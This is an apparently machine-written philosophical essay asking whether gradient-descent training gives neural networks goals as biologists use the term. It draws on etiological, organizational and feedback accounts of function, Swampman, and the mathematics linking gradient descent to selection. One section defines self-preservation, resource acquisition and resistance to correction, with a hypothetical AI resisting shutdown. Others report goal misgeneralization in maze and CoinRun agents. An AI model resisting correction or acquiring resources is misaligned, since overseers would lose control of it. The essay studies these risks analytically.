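# Does Training by Gradient Descent Give AI Systems Goals in the Biologist's Sense?

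## The question and the terms it uses

Teleology, the practice of explaining things by their purposes, is common in biology. Biologists write that the heart beats to circulate blood and that a bacterium swims to reach food. Most modern accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), try to make sense of such statements without appealing to a divine designer or a mind in the bacterium. AI researchers have borrowed this vocabulary to describe neural networks, and some worry that training could give a network goals that nobody intended. So it matters what it would take for a trained network to have a goal, and whether biologists' reasons for describing a bacterium this way also apply to the network.

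The common gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and the cell runs forward. When they switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a new direction. *The type IV pilus steering committee* recounts how Howard Berg worked this out in the 1970s by tracking swimming cells. In uniform water, a run lasts about one second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second, and the cell wanders at random. In a nutrient gradient, the cell compares the current concentration with the concentration a moment ago and delays its next tumble while the concentration is rising. This carries it toward higher concentrations, although it has no map and each tumble still points it in a random direction.

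*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a neural network that moves a mouse through a maze on a screen. The network has 3.5 million adjustable numbers, and its developers trained it on randomly generated mazes with a piece of cheese in each. In a later version of the game, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses, the reward is +1 for collecting the cheese. Agents get good at such tasks. In the five-by-five mazes of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a trained agent needs 4 steps on average to reach a target object, while an agent that moves at random needs 96.

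Both the bacterium and the network seem to pursue something, but the bacterium is the product of billions of years of evolution and has a body to keep alive, while the network is the product of a few million training steps and has no body. How much should that difference count? *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis* (Tovazzi, Muñoz-Gil and Caraglio, 2025) describes simulated swimmers that at first ran and tumbled at random and were rewarded for finding a target. Swimmers that could sense only whether their last step had brought them closer found the target in about 0.6% of episodes at first and about 99% after a million episodes. They did not learn by gradient descent, the method used to train today's networks, but reward can evidently produce something close to what evolution produced in *E. coli*. Whether it also produces a goal depends on how we define a goal.

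### How training changes a network

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies and adds along the way are its parameters, and they start out more or less random. To train it, engineers first choose a loss, which is a number measuring how far the output is from what they want. Gradient descent then changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives the rule in its standard form:

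s → s − η∇L

Here s is the full list of parameter values and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The minus sign moves each parameter in the direction opposite to its slope, and the learning rate η keeps the step small.

Suppose a network has a single parameter s and outputs s times its input. For the input 2 the correct output is 6, so s should be 3. If s starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. With squared error as the loss, L is 16 and its slope with respect to s is −16. With η = 0.05, the first step raises s by 0.8 to 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. The next step raises s by only 0.48, because the slope flattens as the error shrinks. The rule uses only the slope at the current value of s and does not calculate where later steps will lead.

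Training a real network does this for millions or billions of parameters at once, and seldom uses all the data for each step. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) contrasts plain gradient descent, which computes the slope from the whole data set and often gets stuck at a mediocre solution, with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from small random samples. The noise in these estimates can move the parameters away from a mediocre solution.

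The source of the feedback varies more. In supervised learning, the feedback gives the correct output for each input, such as the label "dog" for a photograph of a dog. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right answer. The system acts, its actions affect what it meets next, and a reward score drives the changes. This training shapes a policy, the mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. In the simplest version, the network assigns a probability p to each possible action, the agent takes one of them, and the update is s → s + ηR∇log p, where R is the reward that followed. If the mouse turned left and got the cheese, a left turn in that situation becomes more likely. If R was zero, nothing changes. The reward sets the size of the change to the parameters, but the network need not receive it as an input.

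In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) follows this line of work from 2013, when a simple network learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, to 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Textbook theory in this field already uses the word "goal". Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward function assigns a number to each possible experience, and that the theory treats the agent's goal as getting as much accumulated reward as it can. This is a convention for stating the task the designers want done. It doesn't determine whether the trained network has that goal, some other goal, or none.

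Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through both kinds of training. In the first stage, the network reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). The loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually comes next. It is about 2.3 for a probability of one in ten and about 0.7 for one in two. This is supervised learning, with the text itself supplying the answers. Goals can still come into it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that people wrote the training text to achieve things, and argues that a network can predict the next word by inferring and representing what sort of agent probably wrote the passage, including that agent's aims.

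In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model for the work they want it to do, and much of this is reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, which are scored using, for example, human preferences or an automatic check of a mathematical result. Gradient descent then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that improvements come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

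### Functions and goals

The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes functions from goals, which everyday talk of purpose confuses. A function is what a part or trait is for. A goal is the end state that a process, or the behaviour of a whole system, is directed towards. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. Antlers are not an activity, whereas the circulation of the blood can be described as a process with an end. Even so, the heart is not an agent that wants blood to circulate. Where behaviour has a goal, the goal belongs to the animal. For example, "the goal of the swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate" means the same as "the swallow's goal, in flying south, is to reach a warmer climate". Statements about function do not always translate in this way. The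 function of a heart is to pump, but it does not follow that pumping is the animal's goal.

The distinction applies fairly easily to networks. If a group of units in the maze network responds to cheese, their function may well be to detect cheese, but that leaves open whether the network as a whole has a goal.

A bird's courtship dance has the same function and goal, which is to attract mates, but in 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright described a behaviour whose function and goal differ. Freshwater plankton change their depth over the course of the day, and experiments with artificial lights show that they keep the brightness around them roughly constant. Wright concluded that the goal of this behaviour is constant light, while its function is a constant supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but accepts Wright's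 point. The plankton respond to light but benefit from something correlated with it, and an experimenter can break that correlation with a lamp.

Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of reaching the goal. Okasha disagrees, because reaching the goal would then contribute to survival too, and could equally well be called the function. The goal and the function are clearly separate only when the function is a correlate of reaching the goal that lies outside this causal chain.

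### Three accounts and an old quarrel

Philosophers have offered three main accounts of where purposes come from. On the etiological account, purposes come from a history in which something survived or multiplied because of its effects. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood is why hearts persisted through past generations. Philosophers call such an effect a selected effect.

On the organizational account, purposes come from a system whose parts and activities maintain the conditions of its own existence. The heart pumps blood through the body, and the blood brings the heart muscle the oxygen it needs to keep pumping.

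On the feedback-control account, a system has a goal when it detects and corrects departures from a target state or path. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues proposed this account in 1943 for machines as well as animals.

The feedback-control account is about goals from the start. The etiological and organizational accounts developed mainly as theories of function, and it takes further argument to get from "this part is for something" to "this system has a goal".

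The disagreement over what makes a process goal-directed is clearest in a dispute between the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. Mayr held that a goal-directed process has an endpoint at which it stops, as the salmon's journey stops at the stream where it hatched, and that an evolved program guides it. By a program he meant chiefly instructions in the DNA. He included the program to explain such processes without treating a future endpoint as a cause. A stream that the salmon has not yet reached cannot pull it upriver, but a program that exists before the journey starts can cause it to swim there. He allowed for "open" programs that learning can modify. He thought that correcting errors by feedback makes such processes more precise but is not part of what makes them goal-directed.

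Nagel found open programs obscure. He also offered a counterexample to the whole view: the knee-jerk reflex is as programmed as anything in the body, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. His main objection was that we cannot see these programs. We judge that the salmon is heading for its stream by watching it, so he thought the definition should rest on whether a system's behavior reaches the same end by different routes and despite disturbances.

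Okasha is surely right that this last argument fails, because how we find out that something has a goal is a separate question from what having a goal consists in. But Okasha also rejects Mayr's view, because a genome is not a fixed set of instructions; which genes are active, and when, depends heavily on the environment. Okasha would keep the idea that the answer lies inside the system, most likely in an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps cause the behaviour. If no such common feature exists, Okasha is prepared to conclude that people project goals onto nature.

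A trained neural network contains something like Mayr's program, a stored list of numbers that exists before the mouse moves and helps to determine every step it takes. Nagel's objection that nobody can observe the program does not apply here, because researchers can read every parameter. But a network that only labels photographs has such a list too. Mayr's view requires the program to encode the endpoint, and reading the 3.5 million numbers does not by itself show whether they encode one.

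### What the accounts have to explain

Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, worry particularly about three kinds of behaviour. Self-preservation is behaviour that keeps the system running or unaltered. Resource acquisition means gaining money, computing power, access or influence beyond what the assigned task needs, so an agent that rents only the server it was told to rent does not count. Resistance to correction is behaviour that hinders people from stopping, retraining or redirecting the system. Any of these could be instrumental, meaning that the system does it to make some later result more likely. For example, a system might resist being switched off on Thursday because it has a job to finish by Friday. The same behaviour could also be a habit left over from training, or an imitation of what people do in the training text, and all three can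 look the same from the outside.

Writers on goals use the word "persistence" for two different things, and Ball (2023) uses it for both in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, a survey of biological agency. In one passage it means the tendency to return to a path toward a goal after being knocked off it, which researchers can measure in swimming bacteria. In others it means a living thing's continued existence, which some theorists take to be the ultimate goal of every organism. Arthur uses the word in a third sense, for how long a set of values stays roughly unchanged. Clearer names for Ball's two senses are "goal persistence" for returning to the path and "self-preservation" for continuing to exist.

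Returning to course after an obstacle does not imply resisting being switched off, or vice versa. In CoinRun, a simple video game used to train agents, reaching the coin ends the episode, so an agent that works its way back toward the coin after every obstacle is heading for the event that stops it. Evidence that a network returns to its course is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it would resist being switched off. To resist, it would also have to register the off switch as an obstacle and be able to do something about it.

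We can test each account of purpose in two ways. First, does it classify trained systems as having goals when we apply it as its defenders state it? Second, can we learn anything from that classification about what the systems will do in situations they did not encounter in training? An account that passes only the first test might be good philosophy but of little use to anyone worried about AI.

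The maze network shows how that could happen. During training, the cheese was always in the top right five-by-five corner of the maze. When researchers later put it elsewhere, the network often went to the top right anyway, though in some mazes it did go to the cheese. CoinRun agents behaved similarly in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They were trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and when it was placed somewhere else, they generally ignored it and ran to the end. Both cases resemble the plankton and the lamp. Someone who assumed that cheese was the network's goal because it was rewarded for reaching cheese would have predicted its behavior wrongly in many mazes.

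Psychologists do an experiment of this kind with rats. Once a rat has learned its way to water in a maze, they move the water. Abel and Ho note that if the rat soon stops going to the old place, researchers take that as evidence that it had a goal and was not just acting out of habit. A network that keeps going to the empty corner fails this test if its goal was the cheese, but not if its goal was the corner, and moving the cheese cannot show which of these was its goal.

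## The etiological account: purposes from a history of selection

Larry Wright, who used the plankton to separate functions from goals, also wrote the formula from which most later etiological theories descend. In a 1973 article, Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both result from the heart's being there, so both meet the second condition. Only pumping meets the first, since animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump. On this formula, to state a thing's function is to explain briefly why it exists. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) describes much of the work of the following twenty years as refining Wright's idea, although several of the philosophers involved have resisted that description.

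Wright's formula does not mention natural selection, so it gives a function to anything that persists because of its own effects. Christopher Boorse published a set of counterexamples in 1976, the most famous of which Garson (2012) retells in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*. A hose in a laboratory leaks poisonous gas, which knocks out any scientist who tries to mend it, so the leak stays. The leak is there because it knocks out scientists, and the knocking out is a consequence of the leak's being there. Both of Wright's conditions hold, so the function of the leak is to knock out scientists, which nobody believes. The same problem arises if a stick floating in a stream gets stuck against a rock and the backwash it creates then holds it there.

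Wright's use of "because" is also a problem. He denied that "X is there because it does Z" just means that things like X did Z in the past. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) objects that Wright never explains how a truth about what X does now could have caused X to be here. An effect can explain the thing that produces it only if an earlier instance of that thing had the same effect.

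### Selection among copies

Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan independently proposed the same repair, in 1983 and 1984. The function of a trait is, roughly, the effect for which selection favoured it. In Millikan's version, an item has the proper function F if it is a copy of earlier items (or a copy of a copy), those items did F partly because of the features it shares with them, and it exists because they did F. Hearts have the function of pumping because ancestral hearts, by pumping, helped animals leave offspring with the genes for building such hearts. The leak has no such history, since it was not copied from earlier leaks that knocked people out or selected over leaks that did not.

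Millikan adds a second way to have a function, for things that have no ancestors. Garson illustrates it with an imaginary chameleon that produces a new skin pattern, not copied from any earlier one. The mechanism that produced the pattern has the function of hiding the chameleon and normally does so by producing patterns, so the new pattern has the derived function of hiding the chameleon. In the same way, a can opener that works on an entirely new principle is for opening cans, even if it has never opened one, because its inventor meant it to open them.

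Garson (2016) says in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that the repair does three things any theory of function should do. It distinguishes functions from lucky accidents. Noses help us breathe and also hold up glasses, but glasses played no part in the evolution of noses. It explains why a trait exists, as when biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. It also accounts for malfunction.

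Millikan thinks rival theories of function fail to explain malfunction. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it diseased. If an item's function were something it can do now, this heart would not have the function of pumping and could not fail at it. Resemblance to hearts that do pump doesn't explain its function either, since a piece of driftwood can closely resemble an oar without being a defective oar. For Millikan, the diseased heart has its function because it descends from hearts that pumped. Items with a function need not usually perform it. Even if most mating displays of some species fail to attract a mate, attracting one is still their function.

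### Selection without copying

Some functions are too recent to have evolved. One area of the brain responds to written words in a language the person can read. Neuroscientists tend to think its function is to recognise those words, but people have not been writing for long enough to evolve a brain area for reading. Millikan could treat this as a derived function. Garson thinks that is needlessly complicated, and argues that selection within a single brain can confer functions directly.

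Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, do not copy themselves but only persist or disappear, so Garson widens the definition. On his account, a trait's function is whatever activity contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. That is, the activity helped the trait leave more copies, or last better, than the alternatives did.

The standard example comes from experiments that Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel did on kittens in the 1960s. In a normal cat, about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex respond to either eye. Wiesel and Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for the first few months of life. Afterwards most of the cells responded only to the other eye, and continued to do so after the first eye could see again. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept the cells that responded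 to either eye. Wiesel and Hubel inferred that the synapses serving the two eyes compete, and that active synapses displace idle ones. The surviving synapses outlasted the others because they carried visual information. On Garson's theory, carrying that information is now their function, and they acquired it within months, in a single animal.

Garson argues that if natural selection confers functions because it does the three jobs, then any process that does the same jobs confers functions too, whether or not it closely resembles evolution. The immune system does them when it multiplies the antibodies that fit an invader. Trial-and-error learning also does them. An animal tries various movements, gets food when it pulls a lever, and comes to pull the lever more often. The function of lever-pulling is then to produce the food. Garson suspects that this, too, is retention rather than copying,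 since the animal keeps a disposition to pull the lever.

Functions from different kinds of selection can conflict, and Garson suggests drug addiction as an example. In addiction, a brain structure may fail to perform the function it evolved for while still doing what selection within the brain retained it for.

The words "within a population" exclude things like rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but being hard is not their purpose. Garson answers that members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting, and rocks lying apart do not. Synapses in a newborn rat do. Several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre at first, but two weeks later only one does, so one synapse can keep its place only if the others lose theirs.

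This requirement also excludes much of what happens in brains. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when one nerve cell often activates another, whether or not any other connection weakens. Garson does not count this as selection and thinks it creates no new functions. A connection that strengthens itself through use resembles the leaking hose, and giving it a function for that reason would bring back Wright's problem.

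Garson admits that the requirement excludes some cases that biologists would ordinarily call natural selection. Suppose two strains of bacteria share a test tube with unlimited food, and one makes up a growing share because it divides faster. The two strains are not one population on Garson's definition, because neither affects how the other fares.

Neander takes the point about rocks further by imagining them in a heap, grinding against each other so that the hard ones wear down the soft ones. Garson replies that in a real population each member affects most of the others, and measures this by dividing the number of pairs that interact by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, which gives 0.4. We could require a population to score well above 0.5, or we could treat having a function as a matter of degree, in which case the rocks would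 have functions only to a very small degree.

Neither suggestion is quite enough. If there are just three rocks, two side by side and one resting on both, every pair touches, so the score is 1, the same as for synapses competing for a muscle fibre. The synapses seem to differ in that only one of them can stay, which the score doesn't measure. The score also depends heavily on where we draw the population's boundary. Garson estimates a score of about 0.08 for one region of the hippocampus, lower than the pyramid's, and answers that the relevant population is only the synapses competing for one target, not the whole region.

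### The duplicate in the swamp

If functions depend on history, two things that are alike in every particle can have different functions. The philosopher Donald Davidson published the best-known example in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, known as Swampman, walks and talks just as Davidson does. But his organs were not copied from anything, so on Millikan's theory his heart is not for pumping and his eyes are not for seeing. Many people think this shows that the theory is wrong.

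Millikan accepts the consequence. Her theory is about what functions are, as "water is H2O" is about what water is, and not about what people have in mind when they use the word "function". Swampman's heart would deceive us just as fool's gold can deceive people who know perfectly well what "gold" means. She argues that in the real world nothing nearly so complex and well fitted for survival has ever existed without a history of selection. Such organization is therefore excellent evidence of that history, as red litmus paper is evidence of acid, but having a function does not consist in being organized that way, just as being acid does not consist in turning litmus red. The same reply answers the objection that William Harvey discovered the heart's function two centuries before Darwin, since people could also recognise water long before they knew its chemistry.

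A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, presents the dispute as a choice between two senses of "optimized". In one sense, a thing is optimized if some process actually optimized it. In the other, it is optimized if its structure lets us predict it well by assuming that it is good at something. Swampman is optimized only in the second sense, and so is a patch of gas whose particles happen, for an instant, to spell out "1+1=2". Anyone who counts Swampman as optimized therefore has to decide whether to count the gas as well.

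*What really lives in the swamp?*, forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, revives Swampman in an imagined experiment. Davidson goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither laboratory is told which it has. Each tries to explain how its subject remembers things and finds its way around, and there is no reason to expect the one with Swampman to do worse. When researchers remove part of an animal's brain and the animal performs a task as well as before, they cautiously conclude that it was not using that part for the task. By the same reasoning, explanations of memory and navigation do not rely on evolutionary history, which Swampman lacks. This argument does not assume that Swampman is a genuine example of anything, so Millikan's reply about fool's gold does not affect it.

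That seems right for questions about how a system does something, but it leaves open why the system exists. Davidson has eyes because his ancestors could see, whereas Swampman has them by accident.

Illness is a bigger problem for the etiological account. Millikan holds that none of Swampman's parts could be defective, because there is no standard for them to fall short of. But the philosopher Louise Antony has remarked that an oncologist would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp as one from Dallas. Perhaps the oncologist is applying some other standard, such as the patient's own interest in staying alive, but in that case history is not the only source of standards. Garson's wider theory reduces the problem a little, because Swampman's brain would start to learn, and so to acquire functions, on its first day, though this would do little to give his heart a function.

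### Whether past effects explain anything now

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, object that selection presupposes functions and so cannot be their source. A heart keeps an animal alive by doing physical work, and selection does none of that work. It is a passive filter that lets through animals whose hearts already pump. They say the same of selection inside the brain, because the brain must first do the work of growing more synapses than it will keep. They add that the etiological account leads to an endless regress, in which today's hearts owe their function to the function of earlier hearts, and those to the function of hearts earlier still.

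The regress stops once we distinguish effects from functions. The first hearts only needed to pump, and so help their owners to leave offspring. Pumping became a function later, in the hearts copied from them. This reply implies that a useful mutation has no function in the first animal that carries it. Garson, whom García-Valdecasas and Deacon quote, accepts this, holding that nothing in biology has a function until it has been through a few rounds of selection.

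A filter such as a sieve does no work and doesn't make the pebbles left in it, but it does explain why they are all large. García-Valdecasas and Deacon prefer to define a function as work that an organism does, moment by moment, against its own decay. That definition is close to the organizational account, and it answers a different question from why hearts exist.

They also point out that the red colour of heart muscle passes from parent to offspring as reliably as pumping does. As they acknowledge, this is an objection only to versions of the theory that treat every inherited feature as functional. Versions that require a feature's effect to have helped cause its retention assign no function to redness, or to neutral mutations that spread only because they are part of a useful gene.

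A harder objection is that history cannot explain what a thing does now. Swampman and Davidson behave alike despite their different histories, and critics conclude that functions of this kind are epiphenomenal, meaning that they cause nothing. The critics are right about causes. The muscle in the chest today moves the blood, and its ancestry explains only how it came to be there. Garson still expects histories of selection to help predict what a brain structure does now. That is reasonable if we treat the history as evidence about the structure, but such evidence can mislead. Ostriches cannot fly, for example, though they inherited their wings from ancestors that did. Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that we exclude such leftovers by counting as functions only the effects that explain why selection has recently maintained a trait.

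Even recent selection history can mislead us about what an animal will do. A frog's leap at its prey still serves its function of catching food. But *What really lives in the swamp?* quotes a 1959 paper on frog vision, which remarks that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that does not move, and will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. We would predict both behaviours wrongly from the function alone, but correctly from knowledge of how the frog's visual system works. The history alone may not be enough to establish whether selection favoured catching food or leaping at small moving things, so we may not be able to save the prediction by choosing the second description.

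### What a process needs in order to confer purposes

For the biological case, *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism* (Rama, 2025) quotes a definition by the philosopher Marc Artiga. Under this definition, a trait has the function F if offspring tend to resemble their parents, individuals differed in whether they had a trait that did F, those that had it reproduced more successfully, and F helped to cause their success. Garson relaxes the conditions on heredity and reproduction, since a synapse can qualify simply by lasting when its rivals do not. But Garson still requires that the rivals' fates affect one another and that the winners succeed because of something they did.

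The order of events also matters. An item, or an ancestor of it, must first produce the effect and then survive or multiply because of it. Garson contrasts selection in the brain with what neuroscientists call neural construction, in which activity strengthens the connections in use or prompts new ones to grow between cells that are active together. Construction is directed from the start towards connections that are likely to be useful, so less selection is needed. A perfectly directed process, building only the one structure the situation required, would produce something useful without any selection.

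The rat's muscles show that the process need not be slow, but it is less clear whether it has to be biological. Garson's 2012 definition specified a "biological population". The 2016 version drops the adjective, but Garson still offers it as a theory of biological function and would not mind if it failed for artefacts. That limit is hard to justify. If a process confers functions because it does the three jobs, an artificial process that did them should too. But the limit is also the simplest way to exclude the three rocks, and anyone who drops it needs another way to do so.

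Millikan sets no such limit, and holds that screwdrivers and words have proper functions. Her theory also allows an artefact, such as the new kind of can opener, to have a purpose without selection among rival versions of it. But that purpose comes from the inventor, and the can opener has it even if it cannot open a can.

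## Whether gradient descent is a form of selection

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, which most biologists still accept as a fair summary. Individuals in a population must differ in body or behaviour, these differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in these traits, so that the young of successful parents tend to succeed too. When all three conditions hold, the population evolves.

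A neural network in training doesn't obviously meet any of them. There is usually only one network, and it has no offspring. But Arthur treats Lewontin's conditions as one case of a more general process, cumulative selection, which needs neither a population nor reproduction. Arthur mainly wants to explain things like ecosystems, or the aspen grove Pando, which has lasted for thousands of years by sending up new trunks from its roots. The conditions apply to any system whose features can take different values:

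1. Variation: the values change randomly over time.
2. Differential persistence: some states of the system last longer than others.
3. Memory: the current state lasts about as long as recent states did.

A change that makes the system less persistent soon gives way to another, whereas one that makes it more persistent tends to stay, so at any given moment the system is probably in a persistent state. Memory lets the gains build up. Suppose a lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters on each, and we try one combination per second. If we spin every wheel each time, we can expect to wait about 10^25 years for the right combination. If each wheel stays put once it is right, we need about ten minutes, even if we have to get the letters right in order. The gains build up with only one lock, and Neander made the same comparison with a single lottery ticket.

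A random search fails Arthur's test because it has no memory. A stack of ever finer sieves also fails, because it only sorts the gravel poured into it and generates no new variation.

### Arthur's case for gradient descent

Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent meets the conditions for selection. On this account, the system is the network and its features are the parameters. The parameters vary randomly because each step uses a random sample of the data. Some parameter values persist longer than others because the loss is steep far from a good solution, which makes the steps large, and nearly flat close to one, which makes the steps small. The learning rate provides memory, since small steps keep each state close to the last.

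One objection to calling gradient descent selection is that its changes are not really random, because the gradient steers them. Arthur replies that selective breeding also steers variation and still satisfies Lewontin's conditions, so counting biased searches as selection does little harm. But a dog breeder chooses which existing dogs will breed, whereas gradient descent computes a single change at each step and makes it, with no alternatives to choose from. This is closer to neural construction, the directed growth that Garson contrasts with selection.

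Gradient descent also doesn't need the randomness. If engineers compute the slope from the whole data set at every step, the same starting values always lead to the same final values. Arthur's first condition then fails, though the trained network may be almost identical to one trained on small random samples. It would be odd if a cheese detector had a function in only one of these networks.

A different problem with the second condition is that a state can persist without being good. The slope is zero at the best solution, but also on any flat stretch and at the bottom of any shallow dip. In reinforcement learning, even a policy that always fails can last forever. If the mouse never reaches the cheese, its reward is always zero, and under the simplest update rule its parameters never change, whereas a real mouse that never found food would starve within a week.

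A process can meet all three conditions without giving anything a purpose. If someone gently shakes a bowl with a marble in it, the marble's position varies at random, it lingers near the bottom, where the slope is slight, and each position is close to the last. But the marble isn't at the bottom for the sake of anything. Arthur aims to explain how complex arrangements can arise by random variation, not to say what functions are, so this example is no criticism of that project. Arthur says the neural network example is there "mostly to stimulate ideas".

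### Two routes to the same place

A better argument for treating gradient descent as selection comes from mathematics. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies a simple kind of evolution. It starts with one network and adds a small random number to every parameter. If this mutation lowers the loss, it stays. If it raises the loss by ΔL, it stays with probability e^(−βΔL), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise the network goes back to its old values.

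Nobody computes a slope at any point. But downhill mutations survive slightly more often than uphill ones, and this adds up. Whitelam and colleagues prove that as the mutations become very small, the parameters move on average by

−(βσ²/2)∇L

per trial, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, and random noise on top. If the test is so strict that no mutation may raise the loss, the network still moves on average in the steepest downhill direction, but at a speed that doesn't depend on how steep the slope is.

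The result is exact only for vanishingly small mutations, although simulations with shallow and deep networks showed the same correspondence for larger mutations. It does not extend to evolution in which populations of networks interact or mutations change a network's wiring.

On the etiological account, functions depend on history, so the fact that gradient descent and the mutation scheme follow the same average path doesn't show that gradient descent is selection. In the mutation scheme, the old and new versions compete for a single place, much like two synapses on one muscle fibre. Gradient descent reaches roughly the same parameters without one version losing to another. Someone who agrees with Millikan that Swampman's heart has no function, because it has the wrong history, can't also say that two networks must share their functions because their training rules have the same average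 effect.

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, by the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank, extends the comparison to a large family of methods. It starts from a standard result about natural selection, that the average value of a trait changes by the trait's variance times the slope of fitness against the trait. Suppose half the birds in a population have 10 mm beaks and half have 12 mm beaks, and the long-beaked birds leave three offspring for every two the others leave. The variance is 1 and relative fitness rises by 0.2 per millimetre, so the average beak length rises from 11 mm to 11.2 mm in the next generation.

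Gradient descent also multiplies a slope, in this case by the learning rate. Frank shows that selection and gradient descent are both cases of one formula, which multiplies a slope by a scaling factor, sometimes with added terms for momentum and noise. The formula also covers Newton's method for finding the top of a curve and Bayes's rule for revising beliefs, so a process can fit it without being selection. Frank describes the formula as a universal mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis.

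The two processes differ in their scaling factor. For the birds, it measures how much beak length varies among existing birds. If every beak were 11 mm long, the variance would be zero and selection could not lengthen beaks, however useful longer ones would be. For a network, engineers choose the factor, and gradient descent can change a single network that has no variants.

A network's weights, the parameters that set the strength of each connection, fail Garson's requirement if they are treated as the population. They do affect one another, because the slope for one depends on the values of the rest. But ordinary gradient descent neither copies nor removes weights, and the maze network had as many parameters after training as before. One weight can also grow without any other having to shrink, and Garson does not count Hebb's rule as selection for the same reason.

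### Behaviours that compete for probability

An agent's possible actions are a more promising population for selection to act on. If a policy turns left with probability 0.1, we can treat left turns as 10% of a population of actions. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the population-policy equivalence. Under it, one kind of training has the same mathematics as evolution.

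Suppose a policy gives each action i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising one score lowers the probability of every other action. If the scores change over time, each probability changes at the rate

dp_i/dt = p_i (dz_i/dt − the average of dz/dt)

where the average weights each action by its probability. Now let r_i be the reward for action i, and let r̄ be the average reward, weighted in the same way. Training should raise r̄. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive what two versions of gradient training do to the scores. They apply the mathematics to a choice among whole policies, but it is the same for a choice among actions.

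The ordinary gradient changes each score at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄). The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, instead of how much the scores change, and this makes the rate simply r_i. Putting r_i into the equation above gives

dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary theorists use to describe how the shares of different types in a population change. A type that does better than average spreads, and one that does worse declines. For two types, it is the equation Arthur uses for the spread of long beaks among finches.

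Suppose two actions have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 and rewards 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.1. Under the natural gradient, the probability of the first action rises at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09.

Under the ordinary gradient, the first score rises at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the second falls at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The weighted average of these changes is 0.1 × 0.09 − 0.9 × 0.09 = −0.072. The probability of the first action therefore rises at a rate of 0.1 × (0.09 + 0.072) = 0.0162, less than a fifth as fast.

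The ordinary gradient puts rare actions at a disadvantage because a low probability slows both the change in an action's score and the effect of that score on the action's probability. If the good action starts at a probability of 0.01, that probability initially rises at a rate of about 0.0099 under the natural gradient and about 0.0002 under the ordinary one. A policy that nearly always does the wrong thing can therefore stay almost unchanged for a long time, which is another case of behavior persisting even though it does not perform well.

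The replicator equation and the ordinary gradient also differ when several actions are equally good. The replicator equation keeps the ratio between those actions constant, as we would expect of equally fit types in a large population. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient favours whichever action was more common at the start, and they call this gradient a "warped" version of the replicator equation.

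Real training moves in separate steps, but the natural gradient still behaves like reproduction. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), the update rule multiplies each action's probability by e raised to the power of the step size times the action's value, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a step size of 1, the probability of the good action in the example rises from 0.1 to about 0.23. The result would be the same if each good action left about 2.7 copies of itself and each bad one left 1.

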